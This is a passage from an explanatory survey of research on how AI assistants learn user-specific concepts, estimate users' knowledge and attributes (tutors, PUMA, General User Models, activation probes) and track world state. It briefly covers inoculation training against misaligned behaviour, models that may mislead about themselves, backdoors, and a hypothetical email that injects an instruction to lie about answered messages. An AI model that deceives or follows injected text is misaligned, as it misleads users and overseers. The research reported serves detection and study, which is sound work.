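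The word for "likely" answers is also open to doubt, because it may rely partly on making answers short. When the model was asked for likely answers, 63% of them were also short, and when it was asked for short answers, 72% were also likely. Adding a request for numbers, which tends to lengthen answers, cut the success rate for "likely" from 67% to 24%. However, the combined request is also harder, and prompting with examples did worse on it too.

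A new word can also be taught with definitions instead of examples. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a word for "hallucinations", the false statements that models make up, using only 20 paragraphs of definitions. Using the new word to tell the model not to hallucinate cut made-up answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, but mostly because the model declined more questions. Its correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had much the same effect, so the obstacle may be that the model can't detect when it is about to make something up.

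A better test of what a word stands for is to use it in a task it wasn't trained for. For example, if a word was trained only through requests for reckless advice, the model can be tested on whether it can use the word to recognise reckless advice. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tried this in a pilot study with two small models. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~z answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. To pass, the model had to identify answers with the trait reasonably well and choose fairly consistently between two answers when their order changed.

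The researchers then also trained words on questions, such as whether an answer showed ~z or which change would remove it. With this training, the models recognised nearly every trait very accurately in new examples, but were often worse at producing the word when asked to name the trait. They also described the words' meanings poorly. When asked about the word for reckless sports advice, Qwen gave a few relevant answers, such as "risky" and "careless", while Gemma's most common answer was "understand". OLMo's most common answers were "entity" and "object", apparently because the word had started as a copy of "thing".

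These words were still useful. Developers sometimes train a model on harmful examples under an instruction such as "You give dangerous financial advice", so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and shows it less in normal use. But any user can bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction. Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with a new word, which they deleted before release. In one test on Qwen, this cut misaligned answers to the typed instruction from 32% to 0.1%. It also protected Gemma and OLMo on sports advice, even though neither model could define the word.

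In a similar project, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) retrained a whole model on documents explaining a new word for a setting in which AI systems were allowed to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour outside that setting, but prompts resembling those used in training could bring it back even without the word. The method also did no better than ordinary written instructions.

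Recognising new examples is still not enough if they share the flaw of the old ones. Africa and Holmes taught a model one word by contrasting toxic replies with polite versions written by another model. The two sets also differed in general style, and the results suggest that the word never came to mean toxicity apart from style. A fair test needs cases where the right answer under the intended concept differs from the answer under other possible meanings, such as rude replies in polished prose, or the urgent message from a nurse inside Ruth's hospital.

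The digit experiments come closest to this, because every sequence has one correct answer and a word that had learned a different rule would soon produce wrong answers. "Urgent" has no such set of correct answers, so somebody would have to find messages on which the rival rules disagree, ask Ruth to label them, and keep those labels out of the training.

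## How can a system estimate what its user knows, wants and is dealing with?

An assistant that has learned what Ruth means by "urgent" still needs to know when she is next at work, whether she has seen the bank's second message, and how much it should explain to her. She will tell it some of this, but it has to estimate the rest from what she does. Researchers built programs that modelled their users this way decades before language models existed.

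### Guessing from stereotypes

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian. Rich wanted it to recommend novels to strangers after asking them very little, because asking for everything it needed would have taken too many questions and she thought people were unreliable when describing themselves.

Grundy therefore used stereotypes, which are bundles of characteristics that tend to go together. New users typed a few words about themselves, and each word could trigger stereotypes. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, predicted a taste for thrills and a dislike of romance. Each prediction had a value from −5 to 5 and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. When predictions conflicted, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by confidence. If one stereotype predicted 3 for romance with a rating of 700 and another predicted −5 with 500,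 the result was (3 × 700 − 5 × 500) / 1,200, or about −0.3. Grundy also recorded where each conclusion came from so it could trace its mistakes.

In Rich's sample conversation, a user describes himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in religion. It recommends a novel about a young woman who nearly becomes a nun. When the book doesn't interest him, Grundy asks about its reasons for the recommendation one by one, starting with the least certain. He eventually says that he doesn't care about the relationship between man and God, and Grundy corrects that guess.

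The 23 people who tried the program liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books it chose with its user models (72%), compared with 54 of the 114 it picked at random (47%). So even crude stereotypes helped, but Rich had written them with almost no data. The first ones triggered also had the most influence, because they affected what Grundy asked about next. Grundy could adjust its stereotypes with experience. Its stereotype of men initially predicted a taste for very fast, suspenseful books, but the values for speed and suspense both fell considerably during the trial. That made the stereotype fit Grundy's users, who were mostly intellectuals, but not necessarily men in general.

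Rich modeled users' traits and left their state to other researchers. She noted that a model of user state has to detect when that state changes. Tutoring programs had to deal with this problem because their purpose is to change what a student knows.

### Tracing what a student knows

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that taught programming languages such as Lisp. The tutor treated the subject as several hundred small rules and kept an estimate of the probability that the student had learned each one. It set extra exercises until the estimate for every rule in a section reached 0.95. The 25 students in the study each did 40 required exercises and between 1 and 49 extra ones.

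Whether a student knows a rule is a latent state. She may guess the right answer without knowing the rule, or know it and slip. The usual way to estimate a changing latent state is to repeat two steps. The system predicts how the state may have changed, then weighs that prediction by the new evidence:

predicted(s) = sum over every s′ of P(s | s′, a) × b(s′)

new b(s) = P(o | s) × predicted(s) / P(o)

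Here s is a state the user may be in now, s′ is a state she may have been in before, and a is what the system did in between. The system's earlier belief, b(s′), is the probability it gave to s′. P(s | s′, a) is the probability that someone in state s′ will move to state s after action a. P(o | s) is the probability of the new observation, o, if the user is in state s. P(o) is the overall probability of o, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

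In knowledge tracing, a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and each observation is a right or wrong answer. Suppose a student has a 0.30 chance of knowing the skill at the start. She has a 0.20 chance of guessing correctly if she doesn't know it, and a 0.10 chance of slipping and answering wrongly if she does. Each exercise also gives her a 0.20 chance of learning the skill if she hasn't already. She gets one answer right and the next one wrong.

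| Event | Calculation | Chance that she knows the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 |
| Correct answer | 0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) | 0.66 |
| Chance to learn | 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer | 0.73 × 0.10 / (0.73 × 0.10 + 0.27 × 0.80) | 0.25 |
| Chance to learn | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 | 0.40 |

(The evidence comes before the change here because the student answers as soon as she starts, but the same two steps alternate.)

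The wrong answer moves the estimate further than the right one did, because people who know the skill rarely slip, while people who don't guess correctly fairly often. Two more correct answers would raise the estimate to 0.96, enough for the tutor to move on. But even if she got every answer wrong, the estimate after each exercise would never be below 0.20, because the method assumes she has that chance of learning the skill from each exercise.

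The results depend heavily on the four starting numbers, which can be hard to determine. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) warn in *StanBKT* that different values may explain the same data equally well. If nobody in a class knows the skill at the start, but guesses succeed 41% of the time and the other two numbers stay the same, the class will have the same average score on every exercise as a class with the numbers above. Yet after one correct answer and one chance to learn, the estimate for a student would be 0.20 instead of 0.73. Longer records of individual students can help distinguish the two cases. Pradhan and colleagues' software also reports how uncertain each number is, while most earlier software gave only a single best value.

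*Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that the standard method also makes the simplifying assumptions that students never forget a skill and that knowing one skill doesn't affect another. Neural networks can track many skills together and often predict students' answers better. However, Pradhan and colleagues report that much of this advantage disappeared on several datasets once researchers added forgetting to the older method, whose estimates are also much easier to interpret.

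### Following a person through a conversation

A conversation contains more evidence about a user than a right or wrong answer does, but it is hard to estimate how likely someone in a particular state is to say a particular sentence. PUMA, which Luo and colleagues built and tested on counselling conversations, uses a language model to judge this. It keeps three kinds of information separate.

- The user state is how ready the client is to change. She may not see a problem, she may recognise one without having a plan, or she may be preparing to act.
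- A separate model describes how that state changes. It consists of written rules about what people in each state tend to say and how different kinds of reply move them from one state to another. PUMA revises the rules when the client's response differs from what they predicted.
- Stored content covers what the client has said about her history, preferences and goals.

To choose its next move, such as asking an open question or giving information, PUMA gives each option a a score, where lower is better:

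G(a) = expected uncertainty about the next state + expected mismatch with the preferred response

The first term favours replies that would reveal more about the client, and the second favours replies that would help her make progress. PUMA approximates this by prompting a language model to consider what it still needs to learn and what would help the client progress, and then to name one action.

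In one test session, a simulated client was unsure about giving a child an asthma inhaler. PUMA asked about the client's worries, explained that such inhalers are generally safe, and then brought up smoking at home. After eight replies, the client was asking for help to quit. Two other systems mostly asked the client how they felt, and after 20 replies the client still had no plan.

Of all simulated clients, 75.9% reached the preparation stage with PUMA, compared with 52% with the best rival system. With a different underlying language model, the figures were 83% and 59%. Removing both PUMA's model of how clients change and the step that chooses actions by their score lowered the 75.9% to 55.2%, so those two parts together produced most of the advantage.

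PUMA was only slightly better at identifying a client's current state than a simpler method, in which a language model just read the conversation. On annotated counselling sessions, PUMA was right 68.9% of the time and the simpler method 66.7%. On 133 transcripts of real sessions, where the task was to identify whether the client was speaking for change, against it or neither, the figures were 63.9% and 60.2%. The gap was larger for predicting the client's next state in those transcripts (53.2% and 43.0%), even though the simpler method used a language model four times the size. An explicit model of how people change may therefore help more with predicting a person's next state than with identifying the current one.

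The success with simulated clients warrants more caution because those clients followed fixed rules. They left the first stage once the counsellor had touched on 30% of the beliefs, motives and possible plans in their profiles, and became more willing to act as the counsellor found more of them. Under these rules, a system that explores many topics will do well. Luo and colleagues say the results are not direct evidence that PUMA would work in a clinic.

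### General User Models

PUMA chose among three states that researchers had defined in advance, but nobody has such a list for everything that might matter about Ruth's day. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) instead let a language model describe the user in ordinary sentences, which any program with permission can consult. *GUMS 1* (Finin and Drager, 1986) had already described a prototype of a user model that serves many applications, but Shaikh and colleagues' system builds its model by watching almost anything a person does on a computer.

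1. A vision model turns screenshots into written descriptions of what the user sees and does. The system can also read sources such as emails and notifications.
2. A filter tries to block anything the user wouldn't expect the system to record, such as a bank password.
3. A language model writes statements about the user, explains the evidence for each one, and gives it a confidence from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly it is likely to go out of date.
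4. The system looks up older statements on the same subject.
5. The language model rewrites the statements and their confidences to take account of the new evidence.

For example, the system watched one of the researchers and wrote, with a confidence of 6, that he periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing. After he sent a colleague some recipes during a meeting, it revised this to say that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, with a confidence of 10. This revision plays the same role as the update in knowledge tracing, but the language model just writes a confidence number when asked, without using an explicit formula.

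In the first study, 18 people each let the system read 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as correct, including every statement with a confidence of 10. Two simpler versions of the system, which couldn't look up older statements, were about as accurate (73% and 74%), but people preferred the full version's statements when comparing the versions.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well the system's confidence in its statements matched their truth. They used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − truth)², where confidence is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and truth is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The full version scored 0.17, while a version that revised statements without looking up older ones scored 0.36. In a second study, the system monitored five people's screens for five days. The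 participants marked 79% of its statements as correct, and the Brier score was 0.28.

Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both studies, but its scores are not very good. Giving every statement in the email study a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18. In the screen study, giving every statement 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the system did. Most of the error came from true statements to which the system gave low confidence. The researchers prefer underconfidence to overconfidence, which could lead an assistant to act on false assumptions.

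But too little confidence can also make an assistant less useful. The researchers built an assistant called Gumbo, which interrupts the user with a suggestion when

P × B − (1 − P) × C > −P × M

P is the probability that the suggestion is useful, B is the benefit if it is, C is the harm of a useless interruption, and M is the harm of withholding a useful suggestion. If B is 4, C is 3 and M is 2, Gumbo should interrupt whenever P is above one third. If it estimates P at 0.3 for a reminder whose true chance of being useful is 0.6, it won't show the reminder. Gumbo's users rated a quarter of the suggestions they saw as 6 or 7 out of 7.

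Some errors came from what the system read. One participant found that it had drawn conclusions about their interests from a phishing email and given them fairly high confidence. An assistant that learns about Ruth from her inbox has the same weakness, because anyone who emails her can influence what it concludes about her.

### Tracking what a user understands about the AI

A system can also estimate what its user understands about the system itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should do this to help people understand them. In agentic interpretability, a language model actively helps explain itself over several turns of conversation. It tracks what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next.

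Suppose Ruth asks why the nurse's message went to the bottom of the pile. An assistant with no idea of what she knows might lecture her on embeddings. One that has noticed she believes it follows her rule about money and deadlines can tell her that it seems to be sorting by sender instead. It can then check her understanding by asking where she thinks it would put a message from another ward.

Kim and colleagues hope that estimating what a user knows could also help people learn machine concepts. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might infer that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and give her puzzles slightly too hard for her to solve alone.

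Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not know why it behaves as it does, or may deliberately mislead the user. For high-stakes work, such as checking a model for deception, they think methods that examine its internal workings directly may be more suitable. They also suggest combining the approaches, with researchers questioning a model while altering parts of its network. A false explanation would then have to fit whatever the alterations revealed. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it is still unclear how well any of this works.

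### Checking an estimate when the true state is hidden

Researchers can't look up whether a student understands a rule or whether somebody is unhappy in her job, so they have to test a user model's estimates against something else.

Many checks of a system's estimates use the person's later behaviour. Corbett and Anderson compared a tutoring system's predictions with students' actual accuracy at 203 steps in the exercises and found a correlation of 0.71. They also looked at a quiz the students took afterwards, because predicting answers in the tutor isn't the same as measuring understanding. Students who had needed more exercises to reach the tutor's standard for mastery did worse on the quiz (a correlation of −0.44). The number of exercises shouldn't have mattered if every student had mastered the rules.

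One possible reason is that the tutor used the same four numbers for every student, so it may have overestimated how much slower learners knew. Another is that some students had learned a different rule. An everyday idea of a list was enough for the early exercises, but not for later ones in which lists contained other lists. The tutor could have counted correct answers on the early exercises as mastery of the intended rule.

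Researchers can also ask the person whether statements about them are accurate, as Shaikh and colleagues did. This works well for facts such as someone's employer, but less well for statements like "values their privacy", which nearly anybody would accept. Asking people to compare statements from different versions only partly solves this problem. Participants also confirmed judgements about themselves, including that one of them was unhappy at work. Rich would have been wary of such answers, since she built Grundy partly because people are unreliable about themselves.

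Trained annotators can judge a person's state from what she says, as they did for the real counselling transcripts in PUMA's tests. They can see patterns that the client might not report, but they have only her words, so a system that agrees with the annotators may share their misreadings.

Researchers know the true state of simulated people because they create it. In *pyBKT*, Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021) generated artificial students' answers along with a record of when each student had mastered the skill, then checked how closely knowledge tracing's estimates matched the truth. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* argues for using such students because classroom trials take a lot of time and work. *BEAGLE* (2026) builds knowledge tracing into the artificial student. The knowledge-tracing estimate for each programming skill determines whether the student's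 prompt describes that skill as unknown, partly known or mastered.

Such tests can show that a method works if real people behave like the simulated ones. Badrinath and colleagues' artificial students learned and slipped exactly according to the knowledge tracing model, so testing on them couldn't show whether real students learn differently.

Kim and colleagues think people's mental models of an AI can't be evaluated directly. They suggest instead asking the person to predict what the AI will do in a new case, then running the AI to check the prediction. For example, Ruth could say where she expects the assistant to put the message from the other ward, and the assistant could then sort it in front of her.

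## What does a language model infer about its user without being told to?

Developers built Grundy, PUMA and General User Models to describe their users. An ordinary chatbot has no part designed for this, yet its answers often depend on an unstated guess about who is asking. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, and if she asks what the capital is, it answers Paris.

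Several groups of researchers have looked for such guesses in models' activations.

### Looking inside a chatbot

In 2024, a group at Harvard University searched for user models in Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, and built a dashboard called TalkTuner to display what they found.

1. They had language models play users of a known age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. This produced a few thousand conversations for each attribute.
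2. They ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat and recorded its activations.
3. They trained a linear probe for each attribute. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations.
4. They altered the activations and looked at whether the chatbot's answers changed.

A linear probe gives each possible group, such as "child" or "adult", a score:

score = w · h + b

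Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network, w is a list of weights the probe learned for that group, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. The probe picks the group with the highest score.

To alter the activations, the researchers added a group's weights to them:

new h = h + N × w

N sets how strong the push is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is (2, 1), the weights for "adult" are (0.5, 1), the weights for "child" are (1, −1), and both constants are zero. "Adult" scores 2 and "child" scores 1. Adding the "child" weights once turns h into (3, 0), so "adult" now scores 1.5 and "child" scores 3. The model then continues from the altered h, while the text of the conversation stays the same.

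The researchers trained "reading" probes after adding a prompt that asked the model about the user, and "control" probes on the activations at the end of the user's own message. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports accuracies of 94–98% for the reading probes and 91–96% for the control probes. The control probes were slightly less accurate but better for changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "upper class", Llama-2-Chat recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments, and a stronger push led to higher prices.

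The same group extended the work to several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They tested separately whether a user's attributes affect the activations and whether changing the activations affects the answers. Across 120 requests, changing the activations had the same effects on the answers as telling the model about the user in the prompt. Their probes, trained only on role-played conversations, identified the gender of real Reddit users from their comments 89.5% of the time.

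Role-playing has limits as a source of data. Chen and colleagues originally included non-binary users but removed the category because the generated conversations had many problems, such as confusing gender identity with sexual orientation.

### When the user changes partway through

If a probe tracks the model's estimate of its user, its output should change when someone else takes over the conversation. One small experiment tested this on Llama 3.2 3B. The experimenter trained age probes on 600 role-played conversations, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 48 new ones in which the age group changed after the user's second message. When the new user announced the change, for example by saying she was the child's mother, the probe's output switched almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two more exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age group.

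In one of the unannounced changes, a child asks for a story about a flying brontosaurus, and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. A commenter on the experiment pointed out that the probe might be detecting the topic. It might also be detecting something introduced by the elicitation prompt, "I think the age of this user is", which the experimenter added to the end of each conversation.

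The prompt could lead the model to estimate the user's age when it never would in normal use. The probe could also succeed by detecting the topic of conversation, even if the model has no estimate of age. If the role-played older users often talked about retirement, an age probe might put Ruth, who writes about pensions all day, in the oldest group because it had learned to detect that subject.

The experimenter also asked the model directly which age group the user belonged to, and it overwhelmingly answered "child". Perhaps it had an accurate estimate that it couldn't report, but the result would also make sense if the probe had only learned which words children and adults use.

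### Which controls answer the objection?

The control probes work without a prompt, which largely resolves the worry about the prompt. To test the worry about wording, Garg trained a classifier on the released TalkTuner conversations using only short runs of words and letters, without a language model.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
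|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The classifier did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, depending on the attribute. So some of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's writing style.

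This doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat has no user model. The role-played users gave themselves away so plainly that no probe could have done much better than the wording, whatever was in the activations. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. (Some probes do pass this kind of test. In one comparison, a probe for whether statements were true scored 97%, against 49% for wording alone.)

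The Reddit result is harder to attribute to the style of role-played users, because real people wrote the comments. Topic could still explain the result, since men and women may on average comment on different subjects.

The interventions are better evidence, because a classifier that only detects words can't change a chatbot's answers. They show that certain directions in the activations affect how the chatbot treats its user. But putting a model into a state doesn't show that it enters that state without intervention in everyday conversation.

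*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) deals with the wording problem through the design of its conversations. It used 121 simple claims, many of them common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A simulated user hinted that she believed a claim, disbelieved it or was unsure. The conversation then moved to unrelated subjects for three to six turns before she returned to the claim with a neutral question. The probe used the activations at the end of that question and was tested only on claims absent from its training.

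Immediately after the user's first message, the probe on Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief 93.1% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a classifier that used only the text. The detour lowered these figures to 81.7% and 57.9%, so it removed most of the clues in the wording.

In the same experiment, when the experimenter stopped the final position in the conversation from drawing on the user's first message, the probe's accuracy fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A separate probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The model therefore seems to look back at what the user said when producing an estimate, instead of keeping a running one. That would also help explain how an estimate could change quickly when a new user takes over.

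However, adding the "believes it" direction to the activations didn't reliably change Qwen's answers. The directions for different claims had little in common, so there may be no general "this user believes it" direction. This experiment gives stronger evidence than Chen and colleagues' work that a probe can detect something beyond wording, but weaker evidence that changing activations affects behaviour. It studied beliefs and theirs studied demographic groups, so the two results together don't fully demonstrate both points for either kind of attribute.

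### What the model assumes and what is true

Researchers usually train probes to predict users' real attributes. But a model can be wrong about its user, and if it is treating a woman as a man, a probe that correctly identifies her as a woman would be misleading.

Choi and colleagues tried to measure a model's "revealed belief" about its user, meaning the assumption that shows in the model's behaviour. They took real conversations and added a request for an invented Wikipedia summary or obituary of the user. Another model judged which gender each text assumed. They kept only the conversations in which the summary and the obituary assumed the same gender.

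They also trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives the original's activations and answers questions about them, such as which nationality the model has inferred for the user. In the real conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched users' true gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief about gender 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. The decoder is meant to report the model's beliefs, so it should pick up the model's mistakes as well as its correct guesses, and it seems to pick up some of them.

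When asked directly, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder was correct 47% of the time, while direct questions got correct answers 26% or 6% of the time, depending on their form. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. Models may also avoid guessing gender, which could partly explain these figures.

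The method depends on finding requests that don't themselves suggest an answer. When the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female. They found suitable requests only for gender, and only for the smaller model.

A decoder that answers in fluent English could make things up. To limit this, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) first passes the model's activations through a small set of concepts, so a person can trace each answer to the concepts behind it. The method can also report user attributes.

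### How much do models infer from real conversations?

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test on newer models. It uses about 34,500 English conversations between chatbots and real people who had described themselves in surveys. These users had no reason to make their age or gender obvious.

The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model from 2026, to guess seven user attributes from about 7,500 of the conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). On education, it did no better than random guessing. The researchers had turned off the model's extended reasoning to save computing costs, so it might do better with reasoning on.

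They also trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes usually beat simple guessing in some of the later layers, but their best scores were only about 70 out of 100 for choosing between two equally common groups and about 40 for choosing among all the groups. Both are far below the 94–98% on role-played users.

Models can still treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and medicine to the ends of the conversations. The recommended salary could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360.

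The topic of the conversation mattered more. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about job hunting or tight budgets. On average, Gemma's recommendations for two users differed by the following amounts.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

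Younger people talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. A model could produce this gap without relying on an estimate of their age. If so, correcting that estimate wouldn't help, but asking about the salary in a new conversation might.

These are averages over single conversations, many of them about set themes such as controversial issues or personal values. A model may infer much more about someone who says where she works or mentions her grandchildren, or about a user whose assistant has stored months of notes.

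### Showing people the model's guesses

TalkTuner showed the output of the Harvard group's probes beside an ordinary chat window. After each exchange, it displayed the probes' confidence scores for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. If the user thought the chatbot was treating her as a member of the wrong group, she could press a button to shift the activations towards another group, then ask for a new answer. In one demonstration, switching the gender to male led to more masculine clothing suggestions.

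Nineteen people tried the dashboard. The probes became more accurate as each conversation went on, and after six turns they were right about the participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight said they were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the system more transparent, and 11 enjoyed it and wanted to use it again.

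Participants trusted the chatbot more when they could see that its model of them was accurate. But some found by using the controls that it gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men, and findings like this often reduced their trust. That is arguably a success, since a chatbot that treats people this way deserves less trust. The controls could also be uncomfortable to use. One participant thought somebody with little money might not like having to set her own status to "low".

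*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces to the internal representations of AI models. Only three are for people without technical training, and TalkTuner is the only one of the 11 that shows information about the user.

The other two displays for ordinary users show traits of the chatbot, such as flattery or toxicity. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested such displays in a randomised experiment with 246 people. Participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how it would behave, then talked to it and judged how it had behaved. Those with a display did about a third of a standard deviation better than those without one, and a display that updated during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. The displays also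 reduced overconfidence. So people without technical training can use information from inside a model, although the study didn't test whether they can use it to correct a model's picture of themselves.

Karny and colleagues had to run an open model on their own machines because their method needs access to the activations. Ruth couldn't add such a display to a commercial assistant that keeps its activations private, so the provider would have to build it.

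Huang and colleagues imagine a more ambitious tool called Latent Mirror. In their example, a user notices that her assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and short walks. The tool finds that the model may have inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once, shows her the passage, and lets her suppress the inference to see whether the suggestions change. Nobody has built it, and the evidence from real conversations suggests that it would be hard to distinguish an inference about her health from the lingering effect of an earlier topic.

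The same methods also pose a privacy risk, because they would let a company read guesses about things its users never chose to disclose. Huang and colleagues warn that companies could use them for targeted advertising. They argue that people should have the same rights over this information as over other personal data, including the right to see it, correct it and have it erased.

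## How does a system keep track of the state of the world it acts in?

Ruth's assistant needs to track facts about the world, such as whether the bank has had its reply, that even a perfect estimate of what she knows and wants wouldn't include. These facts may change several times in a morning. A system can hold them implicitly, in the activations its network computes while it reads about what has happened, or explicitly, in a record it updates after each event.

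Suppose the assistant reads that the bank wrote at nine, Ruth replied at ten, and the bank wrote again at eleven. A system that relies on its activations has to infer from this text that a message is waiting for a reply, while a system with a record changes the entry to "answered" at ten and back to "waiting" at eleven.

### World state inside a network

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether two early language models, BART and T5, represent the current state of the world a text describes. One set of texts begins with the amount and colour of the liquid in each of several beakers, then describes changes to them. The researchers averaged the activations for the words that introduced a beaker and used a probe on this average to choose among all the possible descriptions of the beaker's final contents. For texts from an adventure game, they used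 another probe to judge whether statements such as "the chest is open" were true. The probes often recovered the current state, and editing the activations changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

In BART and T5, the activations for words in the opening can reveal how the story ends. The part of each model that the researchers probed processes the whole text at once, so later sentences can affect the activations for earlier words. Most current chatbots process text from left to right, so they would have to hold the updated state in the activations for later words.

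Findings were less encouraging when *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) examined models' predictions instead of their activations. The results suggested that the models either didn't capture the world state or didn't use it. Supplying the true state during training improved both their tracking and their writing.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) describes probes that extract whole statements from a model's activations. Given a text that says Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the method aims to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Finding "Greg" and "nurse" separately wouldn't show that the model connects them. The method therefore identifies the names and jobs from the activations at each word, then compares those activations in a "binding subspace",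 a limited set of directions in which words that belong together have similar values. Greg's values there are close to those for "nurse" and far from those for "physicist", so the method pairs Greg with "nurse".

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The researchers then tested them in three settings where models gave answers that didn't fit the text: prompt injections (text that tries to override the user's request), backdoors (triggers planted in training that set off bad answers), and questions that brought out gender bias. In all three, the statements the probes read from the activations still matched the text. The models seem to have represented the facts correctly and then answered incorrectly.

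A probe like this might protect Ruth if a malicious email told her assistant to report that every message had been answered. The assistant might repeat the lie while its activations still showed the bank's message as waiting. But propositional probes can only read the kinds of statement they were trained on, and Greg's job stays the same throughout the text, while the status of a message can change.

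Tracking changes seems to be harder. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. It used probes to test whether the activations of Llama 3.1 70B and another model at the end of the text encoded the contents of all the boxes, and found that they didn't do so consistently. Scores in such tests are easy to inflate, because most objects are absent from any given box. If each box holds three objects, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" will be correct for 18 of the 21 objects.

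Llama may still be able to output the correct contents of a particular box, but it might compute them only when a question names the box, as Qwen seemed to do with its user's beliefs in the previous section. If so, there may be no complete internal record for a monitor to read.

### Keeping a world running

Anyone with access can read an explicit record, but something has to update it correctly. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this in simulated worlds. An ordinary program, called the engine, stores each world's state. In the benchmark's maintenance track, the model receives a story in instalments and has to turn its events into changes to that state.

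In one example, a courier takes a card to a gate and a guard opens the gate with it. The story may not mention the courier handing over the card, but the guard couldn't have used it otherwise, so the model has to record the handover too. The engine rejects changes in the wrong format but doesn't check whether they make sense, so a model can mark the gate as open while the courier still has the card.

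To score a run, another language model compares the engine's log with a hidden list of required events. It isn't enough for the gate to end up open, because the log must also show the events that opened it. Programs then check the order and timing. For a cause and its effect, the rule is

last step of every cause < first step of the effect

The engine gives the same step number to all changes that a model submits together. If the handover is step 4 and the gate opens at step 5, the model passes. If it submits both at step 4, it gets credit for both events but fails the causal check, which requires the handover to have a lower step number than the gate opening.

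In the deduction track, the model predicts what will happen next in places such as a leaking space station. The engine calculates the correct answer from exact rules. In one mode, the model predicts one period after another without learning what really happened. In the other, it controls a character and sees the true state after each action. Its score is

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predicted changes + actual changes)

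A prediction is correct only if it names the right item and its exact new value. If a model predicts four changes, three of them correctly, and six changes actually occur, it scores 6/10, or 0.6.

Scores in the table are out of 100. The maintenance scores come from nine stories that all eight models worked through at three levels of difficulty. The last column covers questions about what would be different if the character had acted otherwise.

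| Model | Events and other requirements | Order and causes | Prediction without feedback | Prediction with feedback | 48 time units ahead | "What if" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
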